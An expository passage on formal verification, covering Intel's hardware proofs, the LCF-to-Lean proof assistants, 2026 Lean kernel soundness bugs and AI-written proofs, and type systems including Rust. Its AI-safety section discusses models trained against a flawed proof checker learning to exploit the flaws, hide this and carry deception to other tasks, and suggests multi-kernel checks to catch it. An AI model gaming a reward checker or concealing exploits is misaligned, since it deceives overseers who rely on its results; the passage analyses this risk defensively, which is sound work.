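Formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel "ever since" the bug, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work there. The main technique was symbolic simulation, a relative of model checking. Engineers simulate the circuit with symbols on its wires instead of 0s and 1s. An AND gate with inputs a and b outputs the formula "a and b", which covers all four combinations of input values in one run. A wire can also carry X, for unknown. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, so engineers can leave irrelevant parts of the circuit unknown and keep the formulas small. Intel's tools store the formulas as binary decision diagrams.

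Intel began formal verification with the floating-point circuits of the Pentium Pro, as a one-off research project, and moved the work into product development with the Pentium 4. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel* (Harrison, 2006) reports that designers introduced about 8,000 bugs during the Pentium 4's development, and that formal verification covered roughly 20 percent of the design and found many high-quality bugs. Intel used temporal-logic model checking for bus protocols. It used a proof assistant for mathematical functions on its Itanium processors, because even specifying a sine function bit by bit is hard.

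*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the largest step, which came with the Core i7. The team verified the execution cluster, which carries out the computation for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which a processor breaks its instructions. For each one, they proved that the circuit's result matched a formal specification under stated conditions. They needed an invariant with about 800 parts to prove that the conditions inside the circuit always held. They checked the conditions that concerned the rest of the chip during ordinary simulations of the whole processor.

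Intel still ran simple tests early in the project and some stress tests, but it dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until they have hit most of them. Testing every input was impossible, since two 80-bit numbers can form 2¹⁶⁰ pairs. Full-chip simulation was also so slow that all of it, run on a large server farm, amounted to no more than a few minutes of a real processor's running time.

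The proofs took about 20 person-years, with a team about as large as a typical testing team or slightly larger. Three bugs reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any cluster, and full-chip testing caught two more that the proofs missed. Three of the five escaped because specifications were incorrect, and the other two because verification work was unfinished. The project shows that proof could replace most testing of a major component with similar effort. The low bug count is not enough to conclude that proof catches more bugs than testing, because the clusters differ in difficulty and this is Intel's own account.

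After researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws in 2018, Bar Kama and Kaivola also put the same tools to an unplanned use, looking for places where the execution cluster might leak data. They found some that nobody had known about.

### Why hardware came first

*Formal Verification at Intel* (Harrison, 2003) gave three reasons why proof was becoming standard in hardware but not in software: hardware is more modular, more of the work can be automated, and errors can cost more. Automation depends partly on circuits having a fixed number of memory cells. A decision diagram or a SAT solver can often settle a question about one block of a chip without visiting its states one by one.

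The cost of errors gave chip makers a motive that the makers of secure operating systems had lacked. Intel itself paid for the Pentium recall, and it could not repair the chips it had sold because their internal code was permanent. Even at $500,000 per person-year, the Core i7 proofs would have cost $10 million, about 2 percent of Intel's charge for the recall.

Chip designers also had stable specifications. An international standard has defined floating-point arithmetic since 1985, and each new Intel processor must still run old programs. Intel handled changes to the design, the kind of problem De Millo and colleagues had raised for software, by automatically rerunning a selection of the Core i7 proofs every night and all of them every week. Designers reuse components from one processor to the next, so Intel could also reuse much of the verification code. Some software offers similar advantages,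 which Microsoft used in SLAM, a checker for Windows device drivers.

### Current practice

Chip companies now use formal tools routinely, but for selected jobs. IEEE's *Formal verification* describes two. Equivalence checkers use SAT-based methods to confirm that an automatically generated network of gates computes the same function as the engineers' description. Property checkers test temporal formulas, and Intel and Arm require such checks before approving processor and memory-controller designs. In 2025, SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* reported that around 30 to 35 percent of designs used formal verification, with about half of that use coming from ready-made checks for non-experts. The article describes adoption as growing steadily, but a 2022 survey summarised in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* had already found property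 checking in 35 percent of designs.

Chips still fail often. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects said that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, says that the survey does not establish a cause. Its companion paper, *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), says that interactions between hardware, firmware (the software built into a device), power management and workloads can make a product fail even when every formal property has passed. Intel has begun applying proof to firmware security, as Huang (2026) describes in *From Benchmarks to Proofs*. Whole processors remain difficult for model checkers. According to *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order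 Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), earlier model-checking work on processors either proved properties only up to a bound or did not cover the full system.

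## Proof assistants from LCF to Lean

Model checking works best on systems with a limited number of states. To verify a sine function, a compiler or a theorem about all whole numbers, somebody usually has to construct a proof, often in a proof assistant that checks each step. Several of the leading proof assistants descend from LCF, which Robin Milner built at Stanford in 1972 to prove facts about programs.

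### A data type for theorems

LCF stands for Logic for Computable Functions, which Dana Scott devised in 1969 for reasoning about recursive programs. Milner's first LCF system stored every proof in full, which used up the computer's memory, and users could not easily add to its fixed list of proof commands. Around 1973 Milner moved to the University of Edinburgh and set out to fix both faults. His new system, Edinburgh LCF, carried out every step of a proof but kept only the theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the start of a proof to make room for the rest.

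With the proof gone, nobody could check it afterwards, so the system had to make it impossible to obtain a theorem without proving it. Milner did this by making "theorem" a protected data type. Here is a toy version in OCaml, a modern relative of the language Milner's team used:

```
type form = Atom of string | Imp of form * form

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume    : form -> thm
  val detach    : thm -> thm -> thm
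  val discharge : form -> thm -> thm
end = struct
  type thm = Thm of form list * form
  let assume p = Thm ([p], p)
  let detach (Thm (hs, f)) (Thm (gs, p)) =
    match f with
    | Imp (a, b) when a = p -> Thm (hs @ gs, b)
    | _ -> failwith "rule does not apply"
  let discharge p (Thm (hs, q)) =
    Thm (List.filter (fun h -> h <> p) hs, Imp (p, q))
end
```

A theorem (`thm`) is a list of assumptions with a conclusion. The lines between `sig` and the first `end` list everything the rest of the system may use: the name of the type and three rules of inference. The code after `struct` stays hidden. To prove that p implies r, given that p implies q and q implies r, a user writes

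```
discharge p (detach (assume qr) (detach (assume pq) (assume p)))
```

and the kernel works from the inside out:

| Step | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| assume p | p | p |
| detach, using p → q | p → q, p | q |
| detach, using q → r | q → r, p → q, p | r |
| discharge p | q → r, p → q | p → r |

If a faulty script applies `detach` to p → q and r, the rule stops with an error, because r is not p. If a script tries to skip the rules by writing `Thm ([], r)` directly, the type checker rejects it, because `Thm` is a hidden name. Users can therefore write long programs, called tactics, that search for proofs automatically. Bugs in a tactic can make it fail or prove something its author didn't intend, but they cannot make it produce a false theorem.

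A proof assistant's trusted kernel is a small hidden module that ensures the assistant accepts only valid proofs. This guarantee depends on sound rules, correct kernel code, and a working type checker and compiler.

### The language that outgrew LCF

Milner's team designed a new programming language for writing tactics and called it ML, for Meta Language. It had strict types, because a loophole in them would let a script create a theorem without proving it. Programs could pass functions to other functions, so users could combine small tactics into larger ones. Programs could also recover from errors, since a proof strategy often fails and the script must then try another.

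These features also suited many other programs. MacQueen, Harper and Reppy (2020) trace the language from this first version to Standard ML, whose designers began meeting in November 1982. In France, Gérard Huet's group developed Caml, which led to OCaml. Don Syme worked on a descendant of LCF before designing F# at Microsoft. Haskell adopted Milner's method of inferring types automatically, and Rust, whose first compiler was written in OCaml, borrowed type inference and pattern matching from the ML family. The LCF team had designed their language for programming proof tools, not for general use. Gordon thinks this narrow purpose helped, because the designers settled many details by asking which choice would serve it better.

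### HOL, Isabelle and Rocq

In the early 1980s Huet and Paulson improved LCF by posting magnetic tapes to each other. Gordon, by then at the University of Cambridge, wanted to verify hardware, so he adapted their system to create HOL, which uses higher-order logic. This logic allows statements about functions as well as objects. The signal on a wire is a function from time to values, so a circuit becomes a relation between such functions. HOL remained mainly a hardware tool until Tom Melham added a package for defining recursive data types, which made it practical to describe programming languages inside it. John Harrison and Konrad Slind later redesigned it as HOL Light, the proof assistant used for Intel's Itanium proofs.

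HOL also showed that a protected kernel can enforce the wrong rules. Two users independently noticed that its first rules for introducing definitions, which had seemed obviously correct, allowed a contradiction to be proved. Gordon's group added the missing conditions and commissioned a paper proof that the repaired rules were safe.

Paulson's system, Isabelle, lets users describe the rules of a logic as data instead of programming them, so one prover can support many logics. *Isabelle CADE 25 history* (2015) dates Isabelle to 1986 and its version based on higher-order logic to 1993. Researchers later used that version to verify seL4. In *Memories* (2022), Paulson recalls that Huet used LCF code in early experiments with another logic, the calculus of constructions. Those experiments led to Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025. In software, it is best known for CompCert.

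Rocq, like Lean, departs from Milner's design by keeping the proof. It treats each proposition as a type and each proof as a program of that type. For example, a proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Checking a proof therefore means checking the program's type. Tactics build the program, and the kernel checks it when it is finished. Peano Lab's lecture notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* list the practical advantages of storing proofs, which are that people can print them, replay them and check them again with an independent checker. However, stored proofs take up memory, and the kernels of such systems tend to be more complicated.

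### Lean's two audiences

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. He had already created Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that automatically checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data. Microsoft used Z3 to find thousands of defects. But Z3's proofs were too brittle for whole programs, because a small edit to the code could break them, according to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that now develops Lean. Lean was meant to combine such automation with proofs that people guide.

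*The Lean Theorem Prover* (de Moura, Kong and colleagues, 2015) lists software verification first among the system's purposes and formalized mathematics second. Popular accounts that present Lean's use in mathematics as an accident are therefore only partly right. Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, for example, calls it a "strange, decade-long detour" from software.

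Mathematicians still expanded the project to a scale nobody could have counted on. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mario Carneiro, a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl split off a separate mathematical library, Mathlib, in 2017. By October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, challenged the community to check one of his own theorems, which still left "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections.

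AI developers then found a third use for proof assistants, in training language models. A model can write thousands of candidate proofs, and Lean accepts or rejects each one without a human checker. Developers can use those results as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Few other subjects have a checker that is so fast and so hard to fool. Mathlib also supplies worked examples and theorems to build on.

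AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to produce formal proofs. Hales's team spent about 20 work-years on its formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and finished in 2014. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both projects translated arguments that mathematicians had already published.

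| System | What its builders wanted | What they had not planned |
|---|---|---|
| LCF | Checked proofs about programs | ML and its descendants |
| HOL | Hardware verification | A general-purpose prover, used for the Kepler conjecture |
| Lean | Verified software and formalized mathematics | A training environment for AI |

Lean's original purpose has also begun to pay off. By June 2026 engineers were using it to verify SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library.

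### The kernel bugs of 2026

Lean's proof checking is only as reliable as its kernel. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted even though it was false.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of further trees. The kernel translates each of these into a simpler auxiliary type. The translation could drop parts of the original before the kernel had checked them, and an ill-formed expression hidden in such a part led to a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report on July 28.

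A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted Kumar's proof. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as evidence against storing proofs so that a second program can check them, and said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But the release notes for Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), published on August 21, describe a further bug that let a false proof through both Lean and nanoda.

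Paulson's other criticism holds up better. Lean and Rocq build complicated features such as nested types into their kernels. The HOL family derives them from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a false theorem. HOL's early trouble with definitions shows that small kernels can also be wrong, but there is less in them to check.

Some flaws were in memory management and text handling rather than logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free, the 32-bit counter could overflow. Lean might then reuse memory that was still in use, and an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of "False". Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a faulty text-handling function, outside the kernel, that made Lean display a nonsensical short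 "proof" of the theorem as checked. These bugs are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith, but they mattered because AI systems had become good at finding them and were writing proofs too long for anyone to read.

### Kernels with their own proofs

The natural remedy was to verify the checker itself. De Moura announced two verified checkers on October 15 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which they are all true. "False" has no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

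That result has two weak points. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug there could have let a faulty proof through. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Neither is very worrying in practice. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program is a more likely source of error. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both versions.

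The extra assurance required little computation or development time. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) dates the first experiments to July 30, during a period of leave, so the work took eleven weeks. An earlier project to verify a Lean checker, led by Carneiro, had been under way for years. Con-leche is itself a fully verified program, the kind that formal methods researchers of the 1960s hoped would become routine.

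### What a Lean check establishes

Even if Lean's kernel were perfect, people could still be mistaken about what Lean had proved. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask of any AI-generated proof. Soon afterwards, on November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions about it within a day or so.

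| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it. |

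De Millo and colleagues had doubted that anyone would believe a 20,000-line verification. Mathematicians later accepted a proof 850 times that length before they understood it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide posted two days after the release, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. There was a social process, but people used it to examine the statement and the proof checkers instead of the argument.

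The first question is often harder to answer. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. It would be more dangerous to include a condition that no numbers satisfy, because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof, much as Hoare's rules accept the impostor division program.

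Experts can spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Lean code can also omit the main theorem altogether. Of 290 results OpenAI published with Lean code that autumn, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

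A valid Lean proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean may change the argument to make it compile. The formal theorem is still proved, but readers cannot assume that Lean has checked the written proof.

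### Benefit and risk for AI safety

AI that is better at mathematics directly helps any safety plan that depends on proofs. AI can now do much of the proof work that slowed the builders of secure kernels. A small checker also lets people use proofs from an AI system they do not trust, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's motives. AI systems found many of the summer's kernel bugs and also wrote the verified kernels that addressed them.

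The main risk specific to proof assistants comes from using them to train AI models. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the test, and models trained this way have often learned to cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a public wager between two specialists, raises the possibility that a model trained against a flawed checker will learn to exploit the flaws and hide this, and that its skill at deception might carry over to other tasks. The two disagree about whether a proof that exploits a flaw would fool Lean experts for long. The more optimistic one argues that exploits need unusual code that leaves traces, and that experts can examine a suspicious proof safely by exporting it as plain data.

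So far the danger is mostly hypothetical. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. But developers do not publish everything that happens in training, and the more pessimistic side in the wager asks whether some of the bugs that OpenAI reported were first found when a model tried to cheat. A broader risk, which does not depend on bugs, is that training on proofs may improve a model's general reasoning and so bring more powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to specify what they should do.

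The benefits for safety therefore depend heavily on specifications. Experts had agreed on a short formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before it was proved. No comparable statement exists for "this AI system will not cause serious harm", and a better prover does not provide one. The training risk is easier to reduce. Developers can run several kernels, including verified ones, on every proof that earns a reward, and investigate any disagreement as a possible attempt to cheat. This check would not catch a model that learned to prove misstated theorems, since those proofs pass every kernel.

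## Type systems in everyday programming languages

Few working programmers have used a proof assistant, but most have used a type checker. A type is a small specification of what kind of value part of a program may hold or produce, such as a number, a piece of text or a list of dates. In a statically typed language, the compiler proves on every build that the program satisfies its types. Dynamically typed languages such as JavaScript and Python check types only when the program runs.

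Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, give a JavaScript example. A function is supposed to add two numbers, but a programmer calls it with the number 3 and the text "0". JavaScript converts the 3 to text, joins the two and prints "30". TypeScript, Microsoft's typed version of JavaScript, rejects the call once the function declares its inputs:

```
function addNumbers(x: number, y: number) { return x + y; }
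addNumbers(3, "0");      // rejected
```

In Hoare's terms, the precondition is that x and y are numbers, and the postcondition is that the result is a number. The postcondition doesn't require the result to be their sum. This specification is much weaker than the division program's, so a compiler can check it without help.

### Progress and preservation

A language is type-safe if programs that pass its checker never reach a state for which the language defines no next step. Researchers usually prove this with two theorems, following a method that Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen published in 1994. A tiny language is enough to show how they work. Its expressions are whole numbers, true, false, sums, and "if a then b else c", and it has three typing rules:

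- Numbers have type Int, and true and false have type Bool.
- a + b has type Int if a and b both have type Int.
- "if a then b else c" has type T if a has type Bool and b and c both have type T.

A program runs by simplifying one piece at a time:

(if true then 2 + 3 else 0) + 4 → (2 + 3) + 4 → 5 + 4 → 9

The expression 4 + true is stuck because it is unfinished and the language has no rule for adding a number to a truth value. The two theorems show that an expression with a type never gets stuck.

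- **Progress.** An expression with a type is either a finished value or able to take another step.
- **Preservation.** If an expression of type T takes a step, the result also has type T.

To prove progress for a sum, suppose a + b has a type. Then a and b both have type Int, by the typing rule for sums. If either can take a step, so can the sum. If neither can, both are finished values of type Int, so they are numbers and the program can add them. Preservation is just as easy to prove for "if true then b else c". That expression turns into b, which already had the same type as the whole expression. Together the theorems work like a loop invariant. The program starts well typed, every step keeps it well typed, and no well-typed expression is stuck.

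This leaves much unproved. A program that loops forever satisfies both theorems, because it can always take another step. A program that subtracts where it should add also satisfies them, as does the impostor division program, since its variables all hold numbers. Most languages treat some failures as legitimate steps, so a type-safe program may still stop with an error when it looks for the tenth item in a list of nine.

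Type checkers also raise false alarms. "If true then 1 else false" always gives 1, but it has no type. In a full-scale language, a sound checker that always finishes has to reject some harmless programs, because working out whether the bad branch ever runs can be as hard as deciding whether a program halts.

Type safety proofs usually cover a simplified model of a language, and the full language may have flaws that the model lacks. Researchers had proved type safety for small versions of Java, but in 2016 Nada Amin and Ross Tate found a way to give a value the wrong type in the full language.

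### How Rust catches a use of freed memory

In C and C++, the programmer decides when to free a block of memory. If the program later uses the block anyway, it may read or overwrite whatever now occupies that space, and attackers can often exploit this. Most other languages rely on a garbage collector, which looks for unused memory while the program runs and costs some speed and control. Rust, a language from Mozilla whose first stable version appeared in 2015, prevents the error with types. Its compiler rejects this program:

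```
let mut v = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

Line 1 creates a list, `v`, in a block of memory with room for three numbers. Line 2 stores the address of the first number in `first`. Line 3 adds a fourth number, and because the block is full, the program may have to copy the list to a larger block and free the old one. In that case, `first` holds an address in freed memory, and line 4 reads from it. The equivalent C++ program compiles, but its output is unpredictable.

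In Rust every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other variables may borrow the value, but nothing may change it while it is borrowed for reading. Here `first` borrows from `v` on line 2, and the borrow lasts until `first` is last used on line 4. The type of `push` shows that it changes the list, so the call on line 3 breaks the rule. If the programmer swaps lines 3 and 4, the borrow ends before the change and the program compiles.

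The compiler doesn't check whether the list has to move. It would reject the same four lines even if the block had enough spare room, which would be a false alarm.

An owner can also give a value away. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) describes a program with two threads, or parts that run at the same time. One thread sends a list to the other and loses ownership of it, so the compiler rejects the program if the sender later tries to add to the list. The ownership rules therefore also prevent data races, in which one thread changes data while another is using it.

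### Linear types, regions and Cyclone

Two lines of theory lie behind these rules. One is linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard published in 1987. It requires a proof to use each assumption exactly once, whereas ordinary logic allows any number of uses. Linear types apply the same restriction to values. If a block of memory has a linear type, freeing it uses it up, and any later mention of it is a type error. Rust relaxes the restriction to "at most once" and adds borrowing, which lets a program read a value without using it up.

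The other line is region-based memory management, from work by Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin in the 1990s. A region is a stretch of memory whose contents the program frees all at once. Cyclone, a safe variant of C from Cornell University and AT&T, put the name of a region into the type of every pointer. Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues (2002), in *Region-Based Memory Management in Cyclone*, show it rejecting a program much like this one:

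```
int *p;
{ int x = 0;  p = &x; }
*p = 42;
```

The variable x exists only between the braces, so the last line writes to memory the program has already released. In Cyclone, the type of p must name the region p points into. But p is declared before the braces, where the region containing x has no name yet, so no type for p would allow p = &x.

Cyclone was fairly practical. Its developers changed about 8 percent of the code when converting C programs, and only 6 percent of those changes, about one line in 200, concerned regions. Network programs ran as fast as in C, but heavier computations took up to three times as long. In *Experience With Safe Manual Memory-Management in Cyclone*, Hicks, Morrisett and colleagues later combined regions with unique pointers, which are closer to Rust's owners.

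Neither Cyclone nor its academic relatives reached mainstream use. Jung and colleagues suggest this is because no automatic checker can approve every safe trick that low-level programmers use. Some designs banned too many tricks, and others had types so elaborate that programmers were in effect writing proofs. Rust kept a simple rule but lets programmers use operations that the compiler cannot check inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers take responsibility for them. Rust's standard libraries use such blocks widely and wrap them in functions that are supposed to be safe to call.

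Nobody had proved that this arrangement was sound when Rust came into use, and users found several soundness bugs in the type system and the libraries. Progress and preservation could not settle the matter, because that method assumes a fixed set of typing rules and each library with unsafe code effectively adds new ones. Jung and colleagues returned to an older approach that Robin Milner had used in 1978. They defined each type by what a program can safely do with its values, however somebody wrote the code that produced them. They then proved three things:

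1. Rust's typing rules are correct under these definitions.
2. A program that satisfies the definitions never does anything undefined.
3. Several widely used libraries satisfy the definitions, despite the unsafe code inside them.

The proof assistant Rocq checked the entire proof. The definitions used separation logic, which extends Hoare's logic to programs with pointers, so verifying this byproduct of program proof required program proof. The proof covers a model that omits some of Rust's features, and no complete formal description of the language existed. But building the model exposed a previously unknown soundness bug in Rust itself.

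### Types from engineering and types from logic

The earliest types in programming helped compilers generate machine code and had nothing to do with proof. IBM's Fortran, released in 1957, treated variables whose names began with the letters I to N as integers and the rest as floating-point numbers. The compiler needed this distinction because the two kinds of number had different layouts in memory and used different machine instructions. Algol 60 required programmers to declare types explicitly, again mainly so that the compiler could reserve storage and choose instructions. Attempts to prove programs correct had little influence on either language.

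Logicians had been using types since the 1900s, when Bertrand Russell introduced them to block paradoxes. Several later features of programming languages came from that tradition. One is polymorphic inference, in which the compiler works out types that the programmer left out. Take a function that applies another function twice:

twice f x = f (f x)

The function `twice` applies a function f to a value x, then applies f again to the result. Suppose x has type A. Since f accepts x, it must take an A and return a value of some type B. But f also accepts its own result, so B must be the same type as A. The compiler infers that `twice` takes a function from A to A and a value of type A, and returns an A, whatever A is. Roger Hindley published this method for a system of logic in 1969. Milner rediscovered it for ML, the language of the LCF proof assistant, and summed up its guarantee in the slogan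 that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong".

Generics let a programmer write one definition, such as "list of T", for every type T. Girard devised the underlying theory in 1972 to study proofs, and John Reynolds independently devised it in 1974 to study programs. Java got generics in 2004, based on a design by a group that included Philip Wadler and Martin Odersky, specialists in typed functional languages. C++ got a similar feature, templates, mainly because programmers wanted reusable containers.

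Ownership in Rust draws on both formal research and programming practice. Rust's reference manual credits Cyclone for region-based memory management and C++ for move semantics, which transfer a value from one variable to another. Jung and colleagues note that modern C++ encourages programmers to track ownership but that its type system is too weak to enforce it. Types are therefore only partly a byproduct of the effort to prove programs correct, though this doesn't establish how much later they would have arrived without that effort.

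### Gradual typing

A team with a million lines of JavaScript cannot add types to all of it at once. Gradual typing, which Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha named in 2006, allows typed and untyped code in the same program. Where TypeScript has no type for a value, it can use the type `any`, which is compatible with everything. That also opens a hole:

```
let a: any = "0";
addNumbers(3, a);        // accepted, and gives "30"
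```

In Siek and Taha's design, the program would check such a value as it entered typed code and stop with an error. TypeScript omits these checks, and Microsoft's design goals for it explicitly exclude a sound type system. TypeScript's type system, one of the most popular in the world, therefore finds bugs but doesn't guarantee that there are none left.

### Do types reduce bugs?

Gao and colleagues estimated how many JavaScript bugs TypeScript and Flow, a rival from Facebook, would have caught. They randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in public projects. For each bug, they restored the code from just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines and ran both checkers. They counted a bug as detectable if a checker reported an error there and the annotations were consistent with the intended program. Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or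 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.5 to 18.5 percent.

The figure probably understates the benefit, because these bugs had survived whatever testing and review the projects did. Types would also have caught mistakes that developers fixed before sharing their code. On the other hand, the researchers knew where each bug was, and they assumed a real team would have annotated its code thoroughly and dealt with every warning.

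Of the 60 bugs TypeScript caught, it could detect 22 only because version 2.0 tracked null, the marker for a missing value. Hoare, who introduced null references in 1965, later called them a "billion-dollar mistake". Among the bugs that neither checker caught, 78 percent were failures to implement the program's specification, which these kinds of types do not express.

Comparisons between whole languages have been less successful. In 2014, Baishakhi Ray and colleagues published a study of 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages. They counted a code change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They adjusted for each project's age, size, number of changes and number of developers. Eleven languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average. Many readers took the results as evidence for static types and functional programming.

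Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and found serious errors. Ten professional developers helped review 400 of the changes, and the review suggested that 36 percent of the supposed bug fixes were nothing of the kind. One had qualified because "infix" contains "fix". Of the 41 TypeScript projects, 25 contained no TypeScript, only translation files with the same ending. The original study had also tested many languages without allowing for chance. With 16 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is

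1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

After corrections, only four languages clearly differed from the average in bug fixes. C++ had about 17 percent more (a coefficient of 0.16 on a logarithmic scale), while Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. We can learn little about static types from this, since Haskell has them and Clojure and Ruby do not. A 17 percent difference could matter across an industry, but individual projects varied so much that the predicted ranges for C++ and Clojure largely overlapped.

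In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that the reanalysis had mostly reproduced their results and used an overly strict correction for chance. They also pointed out that they had always called the effects small and possibly due to other causes. Even so, 26 of the 30 citations that discussed the findings described them as causal.

A later comparison of TypeScript and JavaScript projects, also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, even found that bug fixes made up a larger share of changes in TypeScript projects (0.206) than in JavaScript projects (0.126). Teams that choose TypeScript may have harder projects or record their bug fixes more carefully, and a survey of finished projects cannot separate these explanations. A simpler reason such studies find so little is that few bugs involve the language. In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), the critics Berger,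 Maj and colleagues reported that only 5 percent of the bugs in two projects they examined had anything to do with the language, so even a type system that prevented all of those would barely change the total.

### Rust in Android

Google's Android data cover a much narrower class of errors, memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not, for example after freeing it or past the end of a list. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor's blog, Google counted 223 such flaws in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 for 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent. In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20 percent for the first time.

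Rust explains only part of the fall in Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities. Most of the fall came by 2022, when only 21 percent of new low-level code in Android was in Rust, according to Google (2022). Google was also writing much of Android's new code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too.

The density of flaws is more direct evidence. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Google had found one in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and engineers fixed it before release. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but even the top of a 95 percent confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Rust because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but that could hardly account for a gap this large.

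Unsafe blocks make up about 4 percent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines had flaws at the same rate as C code, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. The single near miss was in unsafe code, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spent 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures are weaker evidence of the language's own effect, because Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers but did not assign tasks to languages at random.

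### Why programmers adopted types

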